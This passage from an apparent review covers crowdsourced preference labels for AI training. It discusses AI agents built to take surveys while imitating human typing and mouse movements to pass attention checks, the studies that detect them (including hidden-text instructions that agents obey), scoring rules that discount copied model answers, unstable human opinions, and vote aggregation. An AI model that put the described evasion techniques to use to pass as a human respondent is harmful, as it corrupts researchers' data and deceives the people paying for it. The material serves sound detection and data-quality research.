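Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that takes surveys in the character of an invented person. It receives an age, income, education and home state, and remembers its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It also imitates a person's reading time and mouse movements, and types with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every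 time. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, the agent cost about 5 cents a survey to run, while a human typically earns $1.50.

Westwood's paper shows that an agent can complete a survey convincingly, but Rothschild and colleagues object that it doesn't show agents can go undetected on real platforms, where companies such as Prolific track each account's identity, devices and behaviour across many studies. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, and that a later audit by Westwood and Frederick reported suspicious answers without first applying the usual safeguards. One of the objectors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter.

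In a similar dispute over psychology experiments, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in their own Prolific data because of odd response times. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (Chetverikov, 2026) compared the data with results from a similar offline task and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. Van der Stigchel's group accepted that conclusion in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but showed on video that bots made by prompting alone could complete three typical experiments.

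Two large studies in 2026 looked for AI agents among survey respondents. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms. The detector they used flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent on any other platform. The flagged answers probably came from conventional scripts, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that took the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detector. In a trial, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check these results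 because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that these people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. In the in-person group, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five, compared with 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, 9 to 20 percent on five other services, and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. Some online failures may have come from humans who looked up answers or pasted text.

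They also paid experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught every agent built by someone who hadn't seen them. One designer, who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never caught. But that agent took 22.5 minutes, against about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not much reassured by this, because the cost of running agents has been falling so fast.

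Cheaper agents already exist, although they are easier to detect. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine agents, three of which ran free software on a single powerful home computer. Those three cost only electricity to run, while the others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. The free agents never pasted text and rarely failed reCAPTCHA, Google's test for automated visitors, but they always obeyed one of the instructions hidden in the page. The researchers ran these tests in January and February 2026, using models that were modest even then, and did not try to train the agents to avoid the checks.

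### Why the estimates differ

| | What the researchers counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1% | not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | People who failed any of five tests for AI | 6% | 41% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses flagged as automated | at most 1% | 11–16% |

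Every study that compared the platforms found a gap between them, so the gap is probably real. Mechanical Turk, which stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026, had trouble with poor data long before chatbots. An open crowd with no identity checks would be more like Mechanical Turk than like Prolific, which advertises "ID-checked participants". The 1 percent figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for pseudonymous labelling.

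Estimates also depend on whether one counts workers or submissions. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 68 percent of workers consulted ChatGPT at least once, but 1 percent of submissions involved it. Their data also cover every kind of study, most of which gave workers little reason to consult a chatbot, while Xu and Malkin's survey required people to write.

Estimates of how many people use language models to answer can differ several-fold depending on which warning sign is counted. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45 percent of people tried to copy or paste something. That is an upper limit on language model use, since people also copy text to look up a word. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31 percent of people copied or pasted at least once, but a stricter rule flagged only 8 percent of the main Prolific group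 as suspicious.

None of these measurements covers people paid 4 cents to choose between two chatbot answers. The chat histories come closest, because they also show when workers got help with tasks answered by clicking. Workers used ChatGPT more on longer and better-paid tasks, so they may use it less for a 4-cent label, which is quick and pays little. But a worker with thousands of similar pairs to judge has a good reason to automate the job.

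### Looking for the machine

Attention checks were designed to catch careless people, and language models pass them easily. Better checks rely on differences between how people and models behave. One check is based on typing. People pause, correct themselves and speed up unevenly, so Zhang, Walatka and colleagues flagged text that arrived too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. This was their most effective test, and it flagged 37 percent of the Mechanical Turk group and none of the people tested in person. Another check hides an instruction in transparent text, which people can't see but an agent reads and may follow. A third asks a question that a language model can answer but hardly any person can.

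Odd questions can also help detect AI use, but only until workers hear what gives them away. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one person among all the others. When asked the shape of a red ball, most of the suspected AI users said it was a sphere, while everyone else said it was round or a circle.

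Completion time is a poor clue to whether someone used a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model, and 28 of the 44 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer than the rest, a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6, although that difference could be due to chance.

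Simple measures against AI use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific workers to promise not to use AI, the number suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none, which is too small a change to be sure of. When they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of people gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Asking for human answers only on the survey page had a clear effect on one commercial agent, Anthropic's Claude, which then refused the survey in all 30 attempts. Perplexity's agent still completed it in 7 of 30, and Google's Gemini refused every version of the survey.

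Most of these checks need typed text, but a value label is a click. Prolific's detector of AI help also covers only open questions. The payer could ask for a one-sentence reason, the kind of answer in which Rilla and colleagues found agents easiest to tell from people. If a reason takes 30 seconds to write, it costs 5 cents at $6 an hour, more than the fee for the label. Asking for one on one pair in twenty would cost $125 across the 50,000 labels. A worker who consults the chatbot on every pair would then have to write some reasons or risk being caught pasting them in.

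Since a few workers seem to do most of the cheating, Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many studies. That works less well with pseudonymous workers, who can open new accounts.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest moving to physical evidence, such as video, eye-tracking and biometric sensors, which they expect to remain expensive to fake. They acknowledge that the people most likely to refuse include undocumented workers and political minorities, groups that online recruitment was especially useful for reaching. Being filmed would also discourage people from answering frankly about their parents. And a camera pointed at someone's face may not show the phone they are using to ask a chatbot what to click.

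### Discounting what a model would have said

Even if a click doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the answer, the payer can look for patterns across many clicks. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the multi-task scoring described earlier, which subtracts agreement between different pairs. Labellers who copy the same model defeat the original scoring, as do those who always pick the longer answer.

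The remedy is for the payer to put the pairs to a language model too, and to subtract agreement only between pairs on which the model gave the same answer. Write z for the model's choice, s for the shared pair and v for the other one. For a choice between two answers, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbf{1}[r_i(s) = r_j(s)] - \mathbf{1}[r_i(s) = r_j(v)], \qquad \text{with } z(s) = z(v)$$

Labellers who copy this model agree on both pairs and score 1 − 1 = 0. Honest labellers still score for agreement that the model's answers can't explain. In the earlier example, half the pairs lean towards A and half towards B, and an honest labeller follows a pair's leaning 80 percent of the time. Suppose the model does the same. On pairs where the model chose A, an honest labeller chooses A 68 percent of the time. Two honest labellers still agree on 68 percent of shared pairs, but now they also agree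 on 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56 percent, of different pairs, so they score about 0.12.

| The two labellers | Ordinary multi-task score | Score after discounting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both read honestly | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Both copy the payer's model | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both copy another model, which differs on a tenth of pairs | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The last row shows the main weakness. If the cheats share a model the payer didn't try, they can still outscore honest readers.

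Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove a stronger and a weaker version of their result. In the stronger version, no way of cheating raises a labeller's score by more than a small margin, provided the payer's model accounts for nearly all the agreement among the cheats' answers and between those answers and the truth. The weaker version covers only labellers who read some pairs and copy or guess on the rest. It requires that, after the discount, two careful labellers still agree more than two copyists do, and more than a copyist and a careful labeller do.

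They checked these assumptions with five language models on two collections of human judgments. One recorded whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other contained 10,461 choices that Prolific workers and experts made between chatbot answers. The stronger assumption generally failed, because even two runs of the same model agreed in ways that a third run didn't explain. The weaker one generally held if the payer used the same model as the cheats.

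They then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of all labellers copied GPT-4, while other cheats answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On the chatbot comparisons, the method ranked a real worker above a cheat 85 percent of the time on average, compared with 70 percent for the ordinary rule and 65 percent for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, the method scored 77 percent or less and the ordinary rule 43 percent or less, which is worse than chance. The payer could usually beat the ordinary rule by running the model on only half the pairs. The test favoured the method in one respect, because the payer's answers also came from GPT-4. Real cheats use several models, all newer than the ones tested.

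Honest readers also score lower as the model improves. If the model in the example followed each pair's leaning 90 percent of the time, honest readers would score only 0.065, and the payer would have to offer 93 cents a point instead of 33 to cover 6 cents of effort. If it predicted every leaning correctly, honest readers would score zero. Honest people in the minority would still lose points, averaging about −0.05 if 30 percent of the crowd shared their outlook. That loss is smaller than under the ordinary rule, but it still gives them a reason to misreport.

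### A model's opinions at a crowd's price

When a labeller copies a chatbot's answer, the payer receives it as if it were the person's own. Xu and Malkin found signs that this reduces variety. The answers they suspected of coming from chatbots were longer and covered more themes, but were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.54 compared with 0.35 for the rest. Among the suspected chatbot users, 11 percent wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with about 30 percent of the other respondents. The suspected users were also more comfortable with being filmed in private places such as bedrooms, though some of them may have clicked at random on the multiple-choice questions.

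When language models answer for people, the average answer can also shift. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The mean rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. When they removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk mean dropped to 1.22, which no longer differed significantly from the in-person mean. Some of those removed may have been people who use AI on surveys and sincerely see nothing wrong with it, so the filter may have discarded honest opinions along with bad data.

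In the family-duties example, suppose the public is evenly divided over the father, but 40 percent of labellers ask the same chatbot, which always picks answer A. A's expected share rises from 50 to 70 percent, and the reward model learns a score difference of 0.85 where there should be none. The chance that all five labellers agree rises from 6 to 17 percent, so a divisive question is more likely to look settled. Random clicking would not have changed the even split. Buying more labels from the same crowd won't correct the error, because the chatbot would answer the same share of the new ones. The payer would also be spending 4 cents on each chatbot answer, which it could have bought directly for less than one cent.

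## Whether honest paid answers measure values

Suppose the payer in the family-duties example has solved every problem described so far. Each account belongs to one person, who reads both answers, consults nobody, doesn't try to please the payer, and clicks on the answer they prefer. These honest labels may still be weak evidence of what the labellers value, because people can answer a question honestly without having a settled opinion on it.

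### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave a different answer when interviewers repeated a political question months later. On several issues their two answers were barely related, which suggested that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI training data contains them too. For example, a 22-year-old labeller with two healthy parents may never have thought about whether to take in a father, but must still choose an answer.

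Other labellers form a preference while they read, using whatever the text brings to mind. People judge a treatment differently when told that 90 percent of patients survive than when told that 10 percent die. Similarly, a labeller may prefer an answer that opens with the father's loneliness but reject the same advice if it opens with the cost of a care home. The labeller's preference is real at the time, but it might change if the answer were worded differently.

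Labellers may also read the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Repeating the question won't reveal this, since each person can apply their own reading consistently. The father's case also leaves a lot out, such as whether he was violent or whether the family has a spare room, and labellers will fill the gaps differently.

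Doctors' ratings suggest that such gaps matter. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied doctors' judgments of chatbot answers to medical questions. The odds that doctors disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context as when nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in the medicine itself did not change the odds. A payer might therefore reduce disagreement about the father by adding a sentence on the family's circumstances, though missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation between cases.

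The choices on the screen also limit what labellers can express. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) discusses raters who find several options reasonable but have to pick one. Labellers may instead like none of the options. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 21 language models each write sets of four answers to everyday questions. On average, only 15 percent of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 percent. If both answers about the father favour the grown child's freedom, no label can record a belief in filial duty.

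### The same person, asked twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Both use scales of about 100 points, and the researchers called two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. They found inconsistent scores in 20 percent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The rate rose to 55 percent when they included a much wider set of PRISM pairs, so it depends heavily on which cases count as alike.

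In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and the answer were identical both times. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The classification is partly circular, because the researchers used "non-attitude" for content that gives people no basis for a preference, such as a greeting. On questions of value, they mostly found preferences formed on the spot.

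Rewording a prompt changed some people's scores considerably in PluriHarms. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 percent of people's scores differed by more than 30 points, while 71 percent were within 15 points.

The researchers then examined what would happen if a payer removed inconsistent raters, using a different measure of inconsistency. For each person a and harm theme t, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

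$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

One study reports that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points. But the 13 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who were stricter, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half took part and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6 percent may combine these two counts, in which case filtering alone flipped the verdict on about 11 percent of prompts.

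The measure may also penalize careful distinctions, because someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 100 looks more consistent than someone who rates requests for safety advice differently from requests for methods.

A more direct test is to have people make the same choice twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten people who compared the same chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74 percent when their first preference was strong and 59 percent when it was slight. If every choice is either fully settled or a coin toss, a 68 percent match rate means that 36 percent were settled. The sample is tiny, and the questions were about how chatbots use what they remember about a person, not about values. But better evidence is scarce. *Data Annotation as Measurement*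 (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported testing the same annotators twice.

The researchers left out slight preferences when they tested models because those preferences were so unstable. That makes sense for someone who wants a clear signal, but a payer studying public opinion would lose the people who are truly undecided. Suppose 40 percent of labellers firmly prefer answer A about the father, 20 percent firmly prefer B, and 40 percent feel torn and choose each equally often. A gets 60 percent of all labels. If the payer removes the torn labellers, A's share rises to 67 percent. The score difference that the reward model learns rises from 0.41 to 0.69, so the chatbot is trained as if the question were more settled than it is.

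Undecided annotators may also be among the more careful readers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice, and interpreted this as indecision.

### Choices that people don't recognize

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their recorded choice is switched. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the answer the worker had rejected.

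People did not object in 91 percent of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. In 21 percent of the trials, their reasons drew on the answer they had rejected. In 34.5 percent, the reasons matched their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something of it. In another 35.5 percent, the reasons were too vague to trace to either answer. Language models did the initial sorting of these reasons.

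This experiment is weaker evidence against value labels than it may seem. People who forget which of two unfamiliar texts they just preferred might still choose the same one again. The page showed only one answer, so people couldn't compare the two, and some may have noticed the swap without saying so. People also notice more changes when they care about the subject. In earlier experiments, they noticed 13 percent of swaps between photographs of faces, but 33 to 50 percent of changes to their stated moral views. The experiment does cast doubt on using written reasons to check labels, since people can give a sensible reason for a choice they never made.

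Wu also randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's public preference data to test how many errors a reward model could tolerate. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers in a small model. In a larger model, it took 33 percent. With 10 percent swapped, the small model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by 0.9 percentage points, which a payer could easily miss. Because Wu introduced these errors deliberately, the figures don't show how many real labels are wrong.

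### Labellers under strain

Labellers' answers may also depend on the state they are in. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation over ones that move on to practical advice. If, for example, 20 percent of labels come from people in that state, and it raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points, that response's overall share rises by 3 points (20 percent of 15).

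This remains a hypothesis. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material, rather than from people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and a way to audit chatbots for signs of the effect, but report no results. Their planned pilot would test only whether their measures work. To test the cause, researchers would need labellers' records over time or a controlled experiment.

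### How often honest people disagree

Agreement on preferences varies between studies. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 samples, compared with 60 to 75 percent in the work it cites. In Anthropic's early data, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time, and Wu's participants matched the existing labels only 56 percent of the time. If the public splits in the same proportion on every pair, two people will agree 80 percent of the time when the split is 89 to 11, and 63 percent when it is about 75 to 25.

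Questions about values can produce much less agreement. *Whose Values?* (2025) asked people which values social media posts expressed, and the average correlation between raters was only 0.20. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

To find out how much disagreement is stable, a payer has to separate lasting differences from momentary ones. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that person i gives item j on occasion t as

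$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here μ is the true label, β is the error caused by a difficult item, ρ is the person's lasting tendency, and σ is passing noise such as tiredness. In a second version, for subjective questions, the true label can differ from person to person.

Sometimes most of the disagreement between raters is stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people agreed only weakly about how similar two texts were in meaning. Their agreement was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when they rated the same texts again later, their ratings changed by an average of at most a third of a point on a five-point scale.

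The doctors' ratings are harder to interpret. The 186 doctors split on 22.5 percent of cases, but differences in how strict they were overall explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their ratings. The criterion they were applying explained 15.8 percent. The other 81.8 percent is a mix of doctors' lasting views on particular cases and passing noise, which are impossible to separate with this data.

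A payer can infer little about a person's values from the group they belong to. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight datasets of safety ratings. On average, age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for about 5 percent of the lasting differences between raters, and cultural region also accounted for about 5 percent. Groups still mattered for particular items. In most of the datasets that allowed the comparison, about 10 percent of items looked unsafe to exactly one of up to four broad cultural groups, although a stricter test cut this to about 3 percent. For example, one comment attacking the Catholic Church offended none of the eight raters from more secular countries, but it offended all five raters from one group of more traditional countries. A payer who recruited only the first group would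 not have learned that the comment offended anyone.

### Who would work for four cents

A careful reader in the family-duties example earns $3.60 an hour, about half the American federal minimum wage. The work should therefore appeal most to people in low-wage countries and to people elsewhere with few better options. If the answers are in English, labellers have to read English well, which in many countries favours educated people. Paying in cryptocurrency would also favour people who already have a wallet for it. In the United States, young men are the most likely to own cryptocurrency, and they may have unusual views on caring for parents.

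Better-paid crowds are also unrepresentative. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that more than 65 percent of PRISM's participants are white and more than 40 percent come from the United States or Britain, although it covers 75 countries. They couldn't find enough people on Prolific in Malaysia or Zimbabwe for their own study. For commercial data work, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports that AI companies rely on a few vendors whose low-paid workforces may be concentrated in particular regions.

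Datasets of people's choices differ widely in whom they include, as do the surveys that could replace them.

| Source | People | Recruitment | Balanced or representative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early preference data | 115 | Paid | None |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Paid | 473 people in two countries |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Paid $28 to $90 an hour | 2,215 people in five countries |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues' survey | 15,000 | Survey firm YouGov | All, in five countries |
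| Integrated Values Survey | 156,658 | National samples | All, in 92 countries and territories |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues produced both Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons, and the YouGov survey. They had to leave out nearly two-fifths of the paid group to balance it by age, gender and ethnicity. Even then, they avoid calling the remainder representative and use that word only for the survey, which also matched education and region. Using volunteers instead does not easily solve this problem. OpenAssistant, a preference dataset built by volunteers, is mostly in English and Spanish, and the researchers also consider its contributors unrepresentative.

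*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends borrowing from survey practice by defining the target population, setting quotas and recruiting through several channels. Quotas require the payer to know who the workers are, which is difficult when they use pseudonyms. Saakyan and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers with several nationalities may report the one that pays best.

Instead of recruiting labellers, Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn the Integrated Values Survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. Training on these pairs brought a model closer to the target countries' cultural profiles, with errors up to 27.7 percent lower than those of strong alternatives. The weakness is that the respondents never saw the chatbot answers they supposedly preferred.

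### When averaging helps

A payer could reply that individual labels don't need to be reliable as long as the average is. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion labels in 28 languages, similarly notes that adding annotators makes the combined label more repeatable without making individuals agree more.

Suppose 36 percent of labellers have a settled view about the father, as in the simple reading of the three-day test, and 70 percent of those prefer answer A. The rest effectively toss a coin. A's expected share is then

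$$0.36 \times 0.70 + 0.64 \times 0.50 = 0.572$$

The average still favours A, but more weakly than the settled labellers do. Five labels would give A a majority about 63 percent of the time, and 500 labels about 99.9 percent. At 4 cents each, 500 labels cost $20, so the original $2,000 would cover only 100 pairs. A reward model can be trained with fewer labels per pair because it learns from all the pairs together.

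Averaging works here because the unsettled labellers lean neither way. If 70 percent of them instead chose B because it was longer, A's share would fall to 44 percent, and more labels would only make the wrong result look more certain. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters of harm were also more lenient, which suggests that unsettled labellers can lean one way.

Labellers' errors also have to be largely independent. If N labellers work in groups of n, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, they provide only as much information as this many independent people:

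$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. The 0.1 is only an illustration, as nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels.

Finally, the average describes only the people who took part. A random sample of 1,200 people, about the minimum in the national surveys behind the Integrated Values Survey, usually comes within 3 percentage points of the true figure. But if people who label for 4 cents are 10 points more likely than the public to favour answer A, the result will be about 10 points off whether the payer buys 5,000 labels or 50,000.

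## Combining labels into a training signal

The payer in the family-duties example has to train one reward model from 50,000 clicks, and how they combine the clicks determines how much each labeller's opinion counts. Coyne notes that developers differ on whether to average out disagreement or preserve it, and that their reports often give only partial reasons for the choice, or none.

### Taking a vote or pooling the labels

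The simplest method takes a majority vote on each pair and trains on the winner. The payer can also pool the individual labels and train on all of them. The two methods differ in the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In the standard form, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, each label adds −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a score difference into a probability. If three of five labellers chose A, and d is A's score minus B's, the average loss over the five labels is

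$$\text{loss} = -0.6 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.4 \ln \sigma(-d)$$

If the label keeps the 3–2 split, the loss for the pair is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d), where d is the score of the option the majority chose minus the score of the other. This loss is smallest when d is 0.41, as in the earlier example of fitting scores. A majority vote leaves only −ln σ(d), which keeps shrinking as d grows. The other pairs will limit how far the score moves, but a 3–2 split now has exactly the same effect on the training signal as a unanimous vote.

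*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends that the payer remove disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, as noise, but keep disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences, as signal. This is sound advice, but it is hard to apply because a label alone doesn't show why people disagreed.

### Weighting labellers by reliability

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate labellers' error rates without an answer key. The computer starts from the majority vote on each item and treats it as a provisional truth. It estimates how often each labeller departs from that truth, then recalculates the truth with the more reliable labellers counting for more. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. In the simplest version, with two possible answers, a labeller who is right with probability p gets the weight

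$$\text{weight} = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Combining labels works well when each item has a correct label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, with five labels per item. Majority voting recovered 87.3 percent of the correct labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94.4 percent. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries, the method's lead narrowed to between 3 and 3.5 percentage points.

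On a question of value, the "truth" the method finds is the majority's opinion. The table uses the crowd from the peer-prediction examples, where 70 percent of people follow each pair's leaning 80 percent of the time and the other 30 percent hold the opposite view just as consistently. It adds someone who clicks at random and someone who only partly shares the majority's outlook.

| Labeller | Matches the estimated truth | Weight of each label |
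|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority outlook | 80% | 1.39 |
| Careful, partly shares the majority outlook | 60% | 0.41 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 |
| Careful, opposite outlook | 20% | −1.39 |

Careful people with the opposite outlook fare worse than random clickers, because a negative weight reverses their labels. Suppose three of them choose answer B about the father and two people with the majority outlook choose A. A majority vote picks B. Dawid and Skene's method counts all five labels as evidence for A and puts the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favour of A. A payer can set negative weights to zero, but then the minority has no influence.

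Copying can also mislead the method. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which uses a related model, warns that such models assume annotators err independently, and that shared biases or social influence break this assumption. If two-fifths of the crowd consult the same chatbot, they will appear perfectly reliable because they agree perfectly, and the method may treat the chatbot's opinions as the truth. *STABLEVAL* also notes that reliability estimates are unstable when labels are sparse, as they would be if the payer capped each account at a few labels.

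Labellers who want influence also have a reason to agree with the majority. Hao and Duan prove this for a version of the method. Suppose all five labellers start with an estimated reliability of 70 percent, and four of them have chosen A. If the fifth also chooses A, the method calculates a 99 percent chance that this label is right, compared with 7 percent if the fifth chooses B, which would lower that labeller's future weight.

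### Modelling people separately

Another approach estimates each person's preferences before combining them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of features and fits a separate set of weights on those features to each person's choices. This treats a dissenter's choices as evidence of a different preference rather than as errors.

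Fitting weights to each person takes a lot of labels. With 57 comparisons each from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset, the fitted weights predicted 74.5 percent of the choices between chatbot answers that the researchers had held back. For trolley problems, with 69 comparisons each, the figure was 60.1 percent, barely better than guessing. For choices about who should get a kidney, it was 87.8 percent, but each person had made about 480 comparisons and the options had only five features. A pseudonymous account with 25 labels would give a very rough estimate. The payer could model groups instead, though group membership predicts little about a labeller's values.

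Separate estimates let the payer protect people whom averaging would harm. In the Community Alignment data, ordinary pooled training left some people worse off than if the chatbot had picked between answers at random. So did maximizing average welfare, where welfare means how well the chatbot's choices suit a person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Their method in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, and average welfare drops as the minimum rises. The extra weight could also tempt people to overstate how much an answer bothers them.

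### Exaggeration

Suppose five people rate an answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and each wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own. Their honest ratings are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, so the mean and the median are both 60. If the first person reports 0 instead of 40, the mean falls to 52, which is closer to the 40 that person wants, but the median stays at 60.

The first person could move the median only by rating the answer above 60. A report of 100 would raise it to 70, further from their own view. Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof in this setting, meaning nobody gains by misreporting. This result assumes that each person submits only one report. If the first person opens four more accounts and reports 0 from all five, the median of the nine reports is 0.

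The median discards information about how strongly people feel. If the two lowest ratings were honest zeros from people who found the answer deeply insulting to their parents, the mean would be 42 and the median would still be 60. Using the median protects a payer from feigned outrage, but it also ignores sincere outrage.

Labellers can also exaggerate with clicks. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws on work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that ordinary RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. Suppose five people compare three answers, X, Y and Z. From best to worst, three of them rank the answers Y, X, Z, and two rank them X, Y, Z.

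| | X wins | Y wins | Z wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| The two who prefer X claim to prefer Z to Y | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Two people have overturned the choice of three by pretending to prefer Z to Y. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists, among other remedies, rules that pick whichever answer beats every other one head to head. Such a rule would still pick Y here, because Y wins 3–2 against each rival even after the lie.

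### What a strategyproof rule costs

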